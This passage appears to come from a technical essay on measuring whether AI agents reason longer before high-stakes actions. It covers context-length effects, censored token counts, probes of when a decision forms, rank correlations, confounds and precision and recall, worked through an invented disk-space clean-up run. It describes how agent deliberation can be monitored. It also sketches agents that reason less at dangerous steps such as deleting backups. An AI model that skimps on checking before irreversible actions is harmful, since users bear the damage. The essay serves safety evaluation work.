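The amount of text before a question changes how long a model reasons about it. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested five models on the same problems under four conditions: alone, after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays, as the second question in a conversation about unrelated problems, and together with another problem in one message. In 29 of 30 comparisons across two sets of problems, the model's reasoning was shorter than when it saw the problem alone. The table gives average reasoning tokens and accuracy on the GPQA science questions for the first three conditions.

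| Model | Alone | After a long irrelevant text | As the second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 12,364 (85.1%) | 6,939 (82.1%) | 4,722 (83.8%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3,638 (84.1%) | 2,047 (82.6%) | 1,353 (78.5%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10,762 (78.3%) | 3,711 (57.6%) | 4,476 (72.5%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 12,927 (89.6%) | 10,922 (89.6%) | 3,334 (88.7%) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 11,121 (81.6%) | 7,619 (78.0%) | 4,669 (73.2%) |

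Gemini used 74% fewer tokens on the second question and lost less than one point of accuracy, so much of its longer reasoning was probably unnecessary. But gpt-oss-120b lost more than 20 points after the irrelevant text.

The shortening comes mostly from less checking. When Qwen3-32B solved mathematics problems after a long text, its reasoning was 12% shorter before the first candidate answer and 36% shorter after it. Rodionov and colleagues also removed the last 64 tokens from finished reasoning and had the model continue from there. The model ended its reasoning at that point in 21% of cases when no irrelevant text preceded the problem, and in 46% when 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text did. Words such as "wait" and "but" also became rarer with the irrelevant text.

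This could distort any comparison of agents' reasoning at high-stakes and low-stakes steps. Yuan and colleagues found that agents mostly read and explore early in a run, then write files and execute commands later, when the history is long. The steps that can do damage therefore tend to come when models reason less anyway. Higher stakes might increase an agent's reasoning, but the longer history could cancel the increase, so the agent would show no more reasoning at its dangerous steps than at the others.

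Researchers should record the input length at every step and compare steps with similar lengths to see whether stakes affect how much the agent reasons. The uncorrected comparison is still worth reporting, because an agent that stops checking late in a run is dangerous whatever the cause. However, these experiments put irrelevant text before exam problems, whereas an agent's history is mostly relevant. Some of the shortening in a real run may be legitimate, because the agent has already done some of the reasoning at earlier steps.

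### Counts that reach the limit

Developers often limit how many tokens a model may produce in one response. If a limit cuts off the reasoning at 4,096 tokens, that count is only a lower bound on how many the model would have used. Statisticians call such a value censored. Some of the models that He and colleagues audited hit their limits on most tasks.

Treating censored token counts as ordinary values shrinks real differences. Suppose five low-severity steps need 1,000, 1,500, 2,000, 3,000 and 6,000 tokens, and five high-severity steps need 2,000, 4,000, 6,000, 9,000 and 14,000. The averages are 2,700 and 7,000, a ratio of 2.6. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the recorded averages are 2,319 and 3,658, and the ratio falls to 1.6. Dropping the censored steps also gives a ratio of 1.6, because it removes one low-severity step and three high-severity ones.

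The simplest remedy is to rerun the censored steps with a higher limit. If that is impossible, a Tobit model, a regression for censored data, can use what the limit reveals. It assumes that the logarithm of the full length depends on severity *s* plus random variation:

$$\log t_i = \alpha + \beta s_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

A step that finished below the limit *c* contributes the probability density of its recorded length. A censored step contributes the probability that its length would have exceeded the limit:

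$$P(t_i \ge c) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\log c - \alpha - \beta s_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fitted β estimates how reasoning length would rise with severity if there were no limit. The estimate depends on the assumed distribution, and almost entirely so when nearly every step is censored, because the lengths then contain too little information for any method to recover the relationship. A model may also plan shorter reasoning in advance to fit a known limit, and correcting for censoring does not reveal this.

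Medians are more robust to the limit than averages. The median for the low-severity steps is 2,000 with or without the limit, and the median for the high-severity steps becomes "at least 4,096", which is imprecise but correct.

### When the decision forms

Even an accurate count may not measure deliberation, because a model can settle on an action early and keep writing. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested this for the decision to refuse or comply with a request, using thousands of harmful and harmless prompts and four open models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B). The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from each model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning whether the final answer would be a refusal.

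Within the harmful and harmless sets, the probe had an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random refusal above a random compliance, so guessing would score 0.5. A second probe given only the first word did little better than guessing, so the information was in the model's internal state.

They also cut the reasoning off after 20% of its length and generated eight final answers from that point. The answers rarely differed on whether to refuse, and further reasoning seldom changed the outcome. Turning reasoning on left the majority outcome unchanged for 70–97% of prompts. Where the outcome changed, no model became better at both refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. In about three-quarters of the places where the written reasoning switched between refusing and complying, the outcome was already almost certain.

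Ri and colleagues acknowledge that many of these prompts may leave little to decide. Refusing a single prompt is also different from making a choice in the middle of a run. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied the decision to call a tool, which is closer to an agent's step. A probe could sometimes predict this decision before the model had written any reasoning. When they altered the internal state that carried the decision, the model's behaviour changed in 7–79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and its reasoning often justified the new choice.

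Agents seem to decide later when they have to work out their next move. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had gpt-oss-20b fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose one of four moves. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the move it eventually made had a probability of 0.35, not far above the 0.25 of a random choice. By the final quarter, the probability was 0.92. The preferred move changed six times on average and stopped changing a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning.

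The first half of the reasoning affected the move, and the second half usually did not. When the researchers inserted part of the reasoning from another decision, the forced move followed the inserted text, which is further evidence that the written reasoning affects the move.

*Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that can decline to act, found that the decision came even later. Probes placed 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the reasoning scored 0.64–0.68, about the same as a text-only baseline, but the score rose to 0.976 at the end. The paper notes that part of this rise may come from the model's internal state copying the explanation it had just written.

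These results suggest that the timing depends on the kind of decision. This is a concern for step 8 because deleting old backups is easy, and the agent may have settled on the command before it starts reasoning. Researchers could count only the tokens up to the point where the preferred action stops changing. But reasoning after that point can be useful, since a check that confirms the command this time might catch a wrong path another time.

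### What a larger thinking budget bought

If the length of an agent's reasoning were a good measure of useful deliberation, a larger thinking budget should produce better results. The thinking-budget sweep by He and colleagues is one test of this, and the table gives Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass rate at each setting.

| Thinking budget (tokens) | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10% |
| 2,048 | 6.4% |
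| 4,096 | 10% |
| 8,192 | 15% |
| 16,000 | 10% |

The best and worst results differ by about seven tasks. With 80 tasks and a pass rate near 10%, chance typically moves a result by three or four points, so the sweep rules out a large benefit but not a small one. A budget also sets only a maximum, and the model may have used far fewer tokens, so the test doesn't show what happens when the model reasons for longer.

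DeepSeek-R1 gained a little more, solving seven of the 80 tasks instead of one when the researchers raised its limit from 4,096 to 24,000 tokens. Some of that gain probably came from letting it finish reasoning that the lower limit had cut off. None of the tasks it solved at any limit were in the most severe class.

### Alternatives to raw length

One alternative is to divide a step's reasoning length by the model's usual length for that kind of step, which removes much of the effect of difficulty. The table does this for four steps in the disk-space run, using invented usual lengths of 1,600 tokens for writing a script and 200 for a one-line command. The table also shows how many earlier reads were relevant to the action.

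| Step | Reasoning tokens | Usual length | Ratio | Relevant reads before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6. Write a clean-up script | 1,400 | 1,600 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 7. Force-delete the build cache | 700 | 200 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 8. Delete old backups | 300 | 200 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 9. Change the retention setting | 200 | 200 | 1.0 | 1 |

The script no longer stands out, because scripts usually take that much reasoning. The backup deletion now gets more reasoning than is usual for its category, but the harmless cache deletion still gets far more. The categories have to describe the form of the work, such as a one-line command or a script. If "deleting production data" were its own category, any extra reasoning the model always gives such deletions would be included in the usual length and wouldn't show up in the ratio. The usual length should also come from steps with similar input lengths.

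Counting the reads before a write captures some of the care that reasoning length misses. The agent read the backup policy and listed the old backups before step 8, but it read nothing about the cache before step 7. Only reads that bear on the action should count, because agents explore early and a count of all earlier reads would rise through the run whatever the stakes. Even then, an agent that prints one page of a two-page policy gets the same credit as one that reads it all, so researchers need to check whether the read returned the information the action relied on.

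The most direct measure is the effect of removing the reasoning. Researchers replay the step many times with its reasoning and many times without, and compare the error rates. If removing the reasoning before step 8 raises the chance of a wrong deletion from 1% to 5%, the 300 tokens of reasoning save an average of four hours of repairs. An 80% chance of detecting a difference that small requires nearly 300 replays of each kind, which is practical for a few important steps but not for every step in a run.

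Removing the reasoning introduces its own bias, because a model trained to reason before acting may behave oddly without it. In a real run, the model might also compensate with extra checks at later steps, which a replay of one step would miss. Researchers can remove reasoning only from models that let them control it. If a hosted model lets them change the effort setting during a conversation, they can instead replay the step at the lowest and highest settings, although the model may still do some reasoning at the lowest.

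## Correlating reasoning length with severity

Once every step has a severity label and a token count, the simplest test is whether more severe steps tend to have higher token counts. Spearman's rank correlation tests this by ranking the steps on each measure and calculating how well the two rankings agree. It suits severity labels because they show which steps are more severe, but not by how much.

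### The coefficient for the disk-space run

If *Rᵢ* is the rank of step *i* by severity and *Sᵢ* is its rank by reasoning length, the coefficient is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)(S_i-\bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2\,\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}}$$

The rank correlation ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Tied steps take the average of the ranks they would occupy, so the five steps with severity 0 all get rank 3.

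| Step | Severity label | Severity rank | Reasoning tokens | Length rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan the work | 0 | 3 | 900 | 9 |
| 2. Read the log folder | 0 | 3 | 60 | 1 |
| 3. Read the backup policy | 0 | 3 | 80 | 2 |
| 4. List old backups | 0 | 3 | 120 | 3 |
| 5. Compress logs | 1 | 7 | 150 | 4 |
| 6. Write a clean-up script | 1 | 7 | 1,400 | 10 |
| 7. Force-delete the build cache | 0 | 3 | 700 | 8 |
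| 8. Delete old backups | 3 | 10 | 300 | 7 |
| 9. Change the retention setting | 2 | 9 | 200 | 5 |
| 10. Email the team | 1 | 7 | 250 | 6 |

The coefficient is 21.5 / √(70.5 × 82.5) = 0.28. It rises to 0.49 without the plan and the script, and to 0.90 without the cache deletion as well. Removing three of the ten steps therefore changes the correlation between reasoning length and severity from weak to strong.

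A researcher could reasonably leave out the plan and the script, because planning and writing code take a lot of reasoning whatever the stakes, and could set that rule before seeing any data. Leaving out the cache deletion, however, would remove evidence against the agent, because long reasoning before a harmless command is one of the faults the measurement should catch.

Even the full run provides little evidence, because if the two rankings were unrelated, the coefficient would still fall between about −0.65 and 0.65 in 95% of runs with ten steps. The coefficient also depends on the severity labels. With the outcome differences from replay as labels, where a mistake in reading the backup policy loses 90 hours, the same token counts give a coefficient of 0.04.

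Ties also limit how high the coefficient can go. An agent that ordered these ten steps perfectly would score 0.92, because the token counts rank steps that the labels treat as equal. The limit is much lower when severe steps are rare. With only two labels, and a share *p* of steps in the upper one, the highest possible coefficient is

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

In Anthropic's data, 0.8% of calls are irreversible. At that rate, even an agent that reasoned longer at every irreversible call than at any other call would have a Spearman correlation of only 0.15 between reasoning length and irreversibility. AUROC is a better measure for rare events. Here, AUROC is the chance that a random high-stakes step has longer reasoning than a random low-stakes one, and its maximum is 1 however rare the high-stakes steps are.

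### Five models on whole software tasks

He et al. made this comparison for five reasoning models on repair tasks from SWE-bench Lite. They ranked the tasks by how much each model reasoned and by how serious a failure would be on their three-class scale.

| Model | Tasks | Token limit | Rank correlation | Extra reasoning, highest class against lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 300 | 4,096 | +0.002 | Not reported |
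| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 171 | 16,000 | +0.203 | 20.5% |
| o4-mini | 171 | 12,000 | +0.239 | 31.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 300 | 8,192 | None (99.3% of tasks hit the limit) | Not reported |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 171 | 24,000 | None (54% of tasks hit the limit) | Not reported |

The length of Qwen3-8B's reasoning varied across tasks but had no detectable correlation with severity. With 300 tasks, the 95% interval for the correlation is about −0.11 to +0.12, so any relationship is probably slight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o4-mini reasoned more on the severe tasks, and these results are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008 and p = 0.002, respectively). Their intervals, roughly 0.05 to 0.34 and 0.09 to 0.38, overlap too much to tell which model responds more to severity.

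The other two models mostly reached their token limits. Raising Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's limit from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens reduced the number of tasks cut off only from 299 to 298. DeepSeek-R1 hit an 8,192-token limit on 92% of tasks and a 24,000-token limit on 54%. Among the tasks DeepSeek-R1 finished, the trend between reasoning length and consequence was weak and not statistically significant, but those are the tasks on which it reasoned least.

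He and colleagues call the two positive results weak and inadequate. Noisy labels probably account for part of the weakness, because random errors in one ranking pull a correlation towards zero:

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} \approx \rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

If the 0.50 correlation between DeepSeek's and GPT-4o's severity scores is used as an estimate of the labels' reliability, perfect labels would have given correlations between reasoning length and severity of about 0.29 for Claude and 0.34 for o4-mini, which are still modest. It is harder to judge whether 20% or 30% more reasoning is too little, because the ideal amount rises far more slowly than the stakes.

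The audit also compares whole tasks, not steps within a run. A model could reason 30% more on severe tasks but use all the extra reasoning on harmless steps, or reason equally on every task but use most of that reasoning on the one dangerous command. All five models date from 2025, and no published study seems to have repeated the audit on newer models or compared individual steps.

The closest step-level work measures a model's internal state rather than the length of its reasoning. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) trained probes on that state to predict, before the model acted, whether its next tool call was low, medium or high risk. The probes were right for 90.3% of calls by GPT-OSS and 88.5% of calls by Gemma. Those percentages are inflated because most calls were low-risk, but the probes still identified about 70% of the high-risk ones. A model can therefore carry information about the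 risk of its next action, but nobody has yet shown whether it reasons longer as a result. *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026) examines how agents allocate reasoning, but it judges the amount against what the task requires. It would therefore not flag an agent that reasoned briefly and then correctly executed a command that deleted the wrong company's backups.

### Trends across runs and within them

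Pooling the steps of many runs into one correlation can give the wrong sign. Suppose an agent does one job on a hobby server and another on a payment system, each with four steps.

| Run | Severity labels | Reasoning tokens | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobby server | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 150, 140, 130, 100 | −0.77 |
| Payment system | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 900, 700, 650, 400 | −0.95 |
| Both runs pooled | | | +0.52 |

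In each run, the agent reasons least at the most dangerous step. The pooled correlation is positive because the payment run has both higher stakes and longer reasoning throughout. Its reasoning may be longer only because the operator chose a higher effort setting for that run.

The same reversal can occur in real data. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) shows this with the time people spent on 400 visual puzzles. People were quicker on easier puzzles, with the fitted time about 42% lower for a puzzle that everybody solved than for one that nobody solved. But among attempts at the same puzzle, the successful ones took about 27% longer. The two patterns nearly cancelled, so comparing all successes with all failures showed almost no difference in time.

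The models' reasoning was longer on the puzzles that took people longer, with rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.30 for five models. But among attempts at the same puzzle, their reasoning was about 26% longer when they failed than when they succeeded, the opposite of the human pattern. The correlations across puzzles are therefore not enough to show that models and people allocate effort alike.

Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so that last comparison is between different models on the same puzzle. The reversal also didn't appear on a set of relational reasoning questions, where successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed the groups separately, although each model made only five to eight errors. The study concerns difficulty and success, not the consequences of mistakes, but the same problem arises in a severity study, with runs in place of puzzles.

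Comparisons between models can also be confounded. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark in which agents operate computers while other agents interfere, reports that models using more reasoning tokens passed fewer tests, with a rank correlation of −0.697 across ten models. But raising a model's reasoning effort helped five of the ten, made no clear difference to four, and harmed only Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose pass rate fell from 13.5% to 3.0% as repeated reasoning used up its 20 steps. A ranking of models by how much they reason is therefore weak evidence of how more reasoning would affect any one of them.

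### The analysis a step-level study needs

Wang separates the two patterns with a regression that splits each variable into a group average and a deviation from it. For step *i* of run *r*, with *t* reasoning tokens and severity *s*, the equivalent is

$$\log t_{ri} = \alpha + \beta_W\,(s_{ri}-\bar s_r) + \beta_B\,\bar s_r + \gamma^{\top} x_{ri} + u_r + \varepsilon_{ri}$$

*s̄ᵣ* is the average severity of the run's steps, *x* holds the control variables, *u* is the run's own tendency towards long or short reasoning, and ε is the remaining variation. The coefficient β_W compares steps within a run, so it measures whether the agent reasons more at the steps where mistakes are more severe. If it is 0.2, each extra severity level goes with about 22% more tokens. β_B measures whether runs with higher average severity have more reasoning overall. Because the ideal curve is not a straight line,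 researchers should also fit each severity level separately and check whether one slope describes them all.

**Difficulty.** Models tend to reason longer at hard steps, so a link between severity and difficulty distorts the result. The formula for a partial correlation gives the size of the distortion, with *x* for severity, *y* for reasoning length and *z* for difficulty:

$$\rho_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{\rho_{xy}-\rho_{xz}\,\rho_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{xz}^2)(1-\rho_{yz}^2)}}$$

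Suppose reasoning length correlates at 0.20 with severity and at 0.50 with difficulty. If severe steps also tend to be harder, with a correlation of 0.30, controlling for difficulty lowers the correlation between severity and length from 0.20 to 0.06. If severe steps tend to be slightly easier, with a correlation of −0.10, controlling for difficulty raises it to 0.29. The software tasks in He and colleagues' audit are closer to the second case because severity was almost unrelated to difficulty, so difficulty probably does not explain the positive coefficients there.

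Researchers need to measure a step's difficulty separately from the run under study. If they use the agent's error rate with its normal reasoning, a dangerous step that the agent handles carefully will look easy. They could instead replay the step with several other models, or with the agent's reasoning turned off, and record how often the action is wrong.

The first step often involves planning, whatever action follows it. *PRIOR* (2026) counted the reasoning tokens before each tool call as models were trained by reinforcement learning. Before the first call, the average rose from 306 to 391 in one model and from 266 to 385 in another, whose training examples had contained more tool calls. These increases were larger than those before the next two calls, and *PRIOR* attributes them to understanding the task and planning. A linear trend in step position would miss this, so the first step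 needs its own term.

Controlling for context length is essential because Rodionov and colleagues found that models reason less after a long input. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) gives a method for doing so. Question length correlated at 0.669 with how long people took to answer, so a comparison of people's times with models' token counts would partly reflect reading. The researchers used regression to remove the part of each quantity that prompt length predicted, then correlated what was left.

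Context grows with each step, so if dangerous steps always come late, a regression cannot separate the effect of severity from the effect of a long context. To separate them, the study needs some tasks in which a dangerous step comes early.

The regression should include a separate constant for each kind of tool, which serves the same purpose as dividing a step's reasoning length by the usual length for its category. This compares harmless and dangerous uses of the same tool, such as deleting a cache and deleting backups. A tool that is always dangerous adds nothing to this comparison.

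**Logarithms.** Token counts are skewed, and a few very long steps can dominate an average. In the disk-space run, the ordinary correlation between severity labels and token counts is −0.06, while the rank correlation is 0.28. Taking logarithms reduces the influence of the long plan and script steps and expresses differences as percentages. Steps with no reasoning are a problem because zero has no logarithm. Adding 1 to every count avoids the error but treats a change from 0 to 10 tokens like a change from 100 to 1,100. It is cleaner to model separately whether a step gets any reasoning and how long that reasoning is.

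**Resampling by run.** Cheng and colleagues found that one piece of reasoning can support several later actions, so the steps of a run are not independent. Treating 3,000 steps from 100 runs as 3,000 independent observations would usually make the result look too certain. The bootstrap avoids this by drawing 100 runs at random with replacement and keeping all the steps of each run it draws. Researchers refit the regression on several thousand such samples, and the middle 95% of the estimates of β_W gives the interval. If the agent ran each task several times, they should draw tasks instead of runs.

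He and colleagues say that their set of 75 human-labelled tasks could detect only correlations beyond about 0.23. A correlation of 0.23 is the smallest observed value that would be statistically significant, so a study of that size would miss a true correlation of 0.23 about half the time. The true correlation would have to be about 0.32 for an 80% chance of detection.

The statistical power of a study that compares steps depends mostly on the number of high-stakes steps. If log token counts vary about as much as in the disk-space run, with a standard deviation near 1, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of reasoning takes about 17 high-stakes steps and many more low-stakes ones. Detecting a 25% increase takes about 158 high-stakes steps. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible, as in Anthropic's data, finding 158 irreversible calls would mean collecting nearly 20,000 calls. The true requirement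 is probably higher, because the estimate treats steps as independent. Researchers would do better to choose tasks that contain a dangerous step.

### How people respond to higher stakes

Human behavior gives a rough standard for how much extra effort to expect when the stakes rise. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) gave 1,236 students in Nairobi questions that people commonly get wrong, such as judging the chance of a disease after a positive test. Every student first answered two questions for no bonus. The researchers then randomly assigned each session to a bonus of 130 or 13,000 Kenyan shillings for a correct answer, the larger being more than a month's income for the typical participant.

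The hundredfold increase in stakes raised the average response time by 39% (24% to 52%, depending on the kind of question). Performance hardly changed, and the share of correct answers clearly rose only on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have an intuitive wrong answer. There it rose by about 10 percentage points from 38%. At a given level of pay, students who spent an extra minute on a question were only about one percentage point more likely to get it right. Enke and colleagues suggest that many of these problems require the right way of looking at them, which more time doesn't provide.

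*Attention and Social Learning* (2026) reports a slightly larger gain in accuracy for the extra time. Participants with high incentives spent 12 seconds longer on each task and got 69% right, compared with 63% for those with low incentives. They also took about one second less with each repetition, so task order affects time spent in human data too.

The Nairobi data also show that people can respond to the stakes even when the correlation is small. For each kind of question, the level of pay explained only 2% to 7% of the variation in response times, a correlation of roughly 0.14 to 0.26, because the students differed so much in their usual speed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o4-mini fall in the same range. A percentage increase, reported with its interval, is more informative than a correlation alone.

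The comparison is limited because students saw the size of the bonus on screen immediately before the questions, while the models had to infer the consequence of a failure from a bug report. The lowest and highest classes of software fault may also differ in severity by much more or less than a factor of 100.

### Reading the result

A rank correlation depends only on the order of the values, not on their size. If the agent had used 3,000 tokens on the backup deletion instead of 300, the coefficient for the disk-space run would have risen from 0.28 to 0.50. Using 30,000 would have given the same 0.50, although almost all of the extra reasoning would be wasted. An agent can also reach the highest possible coefficient when its reasoning rises only from 200 tokens at its safest step to 210 at its most dangerous. The slope β_W differs between these cases.

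A coefficient near zero also has more than one explanation. The agent may ignore consequences, or its reasoning may have hit a limit. It may reason at length everywhere because tokens are cheap, or reason briefly at severe steps because a person has already confirmed the right action. The average token count and the error rate at the severe steps help distinguish these explanations.

Neither measure shows that the reasoning prevented mistakes. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compares longer and shorter answers that three Qwen3 models gave to the same mathematics questions. On questions that a model solved only some of the time, accuracy peaked near the usual length of a correct answer and was lower for shorter and longer answers. On questions that were easy or very hard for the model, length made little difference.

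A positive slope doesn't show that severity caused the longer reasoning, because dangerous commands often contain alarming words, which could also lengthen it. Separating the two effects requires experiments that change the stated stakes and keep the rest of the step the same.

Both measures also describe an average, so they can hide a dangerous step where the agent didn't reason. Suppose an agent reasons longer at 19 of 20 dangerous steps than at any harmless one, but deletes the backups at the twentieth without any reasoning. A random dangerous step still has a 95% chance of having longer reasoning than a random harmless one.

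## Precision and recall of the decision to deliberate

Researchers can count the dangerous steps that an average hides by treating extended reasoning as a yes-or-no decision. They label each step by whether the agent used extended reasoning and whether the step was high-stakes.

| | High-stakes step | Low-stakes step |
|---|---|---|
| **Extended reasoning** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No extended reasoning** | Miss | Correct skip |

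Three rates summarise the four counts:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{false alarms}}, \quad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}}, \quad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{false alarms}+\text{correct skips}}$$

Low precision and a high false-alarm rate both point to unnecessary reasoning. Unlike precision, the false-alarm rate doesn't depend on how common dangerous steps are, because it is the share of harmless steps on which the agent deliberates.

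### Cut-offs in the disk-space run

In some agents, the decision to deliberate is yes-or-no, as when a router switches the agent to high effort. For other agents, researchers have to choose a number of tokens above which reasoning counts as extended. The table compares four cut-offs on the disk-space run, counting steps of severity 2 or more as high-stakes. Only the backup deletion (step 8) and the retention setting (step 9) qualify.

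| Cut-off (tokens) | Steps flagged | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1, 6, 7 | 0/3 | 0/2 | 3/8 |
| 300 | 1, 6, 7, 8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 200 | 1, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 2/6 | 2/2 | 4/8 |
| 100 | All but 2 and 3 | 2/8 | 2/2 | 6/8 |

With a cut-off of 500 tokens, recall is zero, although the rank correlation between severity and reasoning length is 0.28. Without the plan and the script, the correlation rises to 0.49, but recall is still zero because the only step left above the cut-off is the harmless cache deletion. The correlation is positive because the agent reasoned more at steps 8 and 9 than when it read files, but its reasoning at both steps was short.

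The choice of cut-off can therefore decide the result, and researchers should justify it without looking at the severity labels. One reasonable basis is the error curve. If replays show that reasoning before a one-line command starts to prevent mistakes at about 200 tokens, a cut-off of 500 is too strict for step 8. A script may need a higher cut-off. Researchers can also report recall and the false-alarm rate at every cut-off. The area under the resulting curve, the AUROC, is 0.56 for this run, close to the 0.5 of random guessing. With only two high-stakes steps, a small change at either one would change all of these figures a lot.

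### Rare steps and long runs

Precision depends heavily on how rare high-stakes steps are. If π is their share of all steps, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

A trigger with a recall of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 has a precision of 0.59 if 14% of steps are high-stakes, but only 0.08 if 1% are. In the second case, 1,000 steps contain 10 high-stakes ones. The trigger catches nine of them and also fires at 99 of the other 990. With the same recall, it would need a false-alarm rate below 1% to reach a precision of 0.5.

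An agent's precision will be much higher on a test set full of dangerous steps than in ordinary work. Recall and the false-alarm rate change less between the two, as long as the steps themselves are similar.

Misses also accumulate over a run. If a run has five high-stakes steps, an agent with a recall of 0.9 has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of catching all of them. Raising that chance to 95% requires a recall of about 0.99.

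This calculation assumes that misses are independent. If an agent overlooks danger whenever a command has a certain form, its misses will cluster in the runs that use that form. Fewer runs than calculated will then contain a miss, but some will contain several. Reporting the share of runs without a miss alongside recall is useful, particularly where a single mistake could end the work.

### The confusion matrix of a consequence predictor

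He et al. compared Qwen's severity ratings from the problem report alone with its ratings after seeing the correct fix. The ratings from the report alone could act as a trigger for deliberation, though for whole software tasks rather than single steps. We treat them as the predictions and the ratings made with the fix as the reference labels. The table covers the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite.

| Reference label | Predicted low | Predicted medium | Predicted high | Total |
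|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 47 | 13 | 0 | 60 |
| Medium | 11 | 140 | 45 | 196 |
| High | 0 | 5 | 39 | 44 |
| Total | 58 | 158 | 84 | 300 |

If the trigger fires only on tasks predicted to be high-stakes, it flags 84 tasks, including 39 of the 44 that are actually high-stakes. Recall is 0.89, precision is 0.46, and the false-alarm rate is 18%. All 45 false alarms are medium-stakes tasks, so the extra reasoning never goes to a task with trivial consequences.

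If the trigger also fires on tasks predicted medium, recall rises to 1.00 and precision falls to 0.18. It then flags 242 of the 300 tasks. Flagging all 300 would give a precision of 0.15, so the looser cut-off is barely selective.

He et al. emphasise that the predictor rated none of the 44 high-consequence tasks low, and conclude that none would go to the lowest tier of computation. This holds only if tasks predicted medium also get extra computation. Their main experiment could upgrade only 75 tasks, fewer than the 84 predicted high, so the five high-consequence tasks predicted medium would get no extra computation. Choosing 75 of the 84 at random would include about 35 of the other 39 high-consequence tasks, giving a recall of about 79%.

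They repeated the test on five more sets of tasks, and across all six the predictor rated none of 110 high-consequence tasks low. With 95% confidence, the true error rate is at most about 2.7%. If the rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no errors in 110 tasks is (1 − *q*)¹¹⁰, which falls to 5% when *q* is 2.7%.

The bound applies to a mixture of tasks like the one tested, in which 91 of the 110 tasks came from two sets of similar software repairs. For the other 19 tasks, the same calculation gives a bound of 15%. The bound also covers only the worst kind of error. The predictor put four of ten high-consequence financial questions in the middle class, and it identified none of the three high-consequence mathematics problems.

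The three software sets show the effect of rarity in real data. The false-alarm rates for the second and third sets are approximate because they come from rounded precision values.

| Task set | High-consequence share | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database tasks from SWE-bench Verified | 34% (47 of 140) | 0.96 | 0.62 | About 30% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 15% (44 of 300) | 0.89 | 0.46 | 18% |
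| Multi-SWE-bench mini | 0.8% (3 of 399) | 1.00 | 0.16 | About 4% |

The predictor's precision is lowest on the last set, even though its false-alarm rate is also lowest there. Almost every task in that set is harmless, so a 4% false-alarm rate produces about 16 false alarms for three hits.

All of these figures probably overstate the predictor's performance, because the reference labels come from the same model. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the predictions for SWE-bench Lite instead, it found only 23 of the 44 tasks. It may be worse at judging consequences, or it may disagree with Qwen about what counts as high. Recall also depends on which model assigns the reference labels. DeepSeek put about 164 of the tasks in the highest class, and against those labels, a predictor that flags 84 tasks could not have a recall above about 51%.

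### Telling steps apart and being ready to reason

An agent can have low recall because it doesn't recognise dangerous steps, or because it recognises them but rarely reasons at length about anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the two. It assumes that each step gives the agent some amount of evidence of high stakes, and that the trigger fires when the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the average evidence at high-stakes and low-stakes steps, in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages:

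$$d' = z(r) - z(f), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(z(r)+z(f)\big)$$

Here *z* converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A positive criterion means that the agent is reluctant to reason at length, and a negative one means that it does so readily. Suppose two agents both have a sensitivity of 1.5. The first has a criterion of 0.75, so it reasons at length before 50% of the dangerous steps (its recall) and 7% of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). The second has a criterion of −0.75, so its recall is 93% and its false-alarm rate is 50%. On a test with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless steps, both agents decide correctly 72% of the time, but the first makes most of its errors on dangerous steps and the second on harmless ones.

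The formulas give Qwen a sensitivity of 2.1 and a criterion of −0.1, and Claude a sensitivity of 1.4 and a criterion of 0.6. Claude was both less able to separate the classes and more reluctant to call a task high-consequence. Qwen would have found about 67% of the high-consequence tasks if it had kept its own sensitivity but used Claude's criterion, so roughly half of the gap in recall comes from Claude's reluctance. Qwen's sensitivity may be higher partly because it also wrote the labels.

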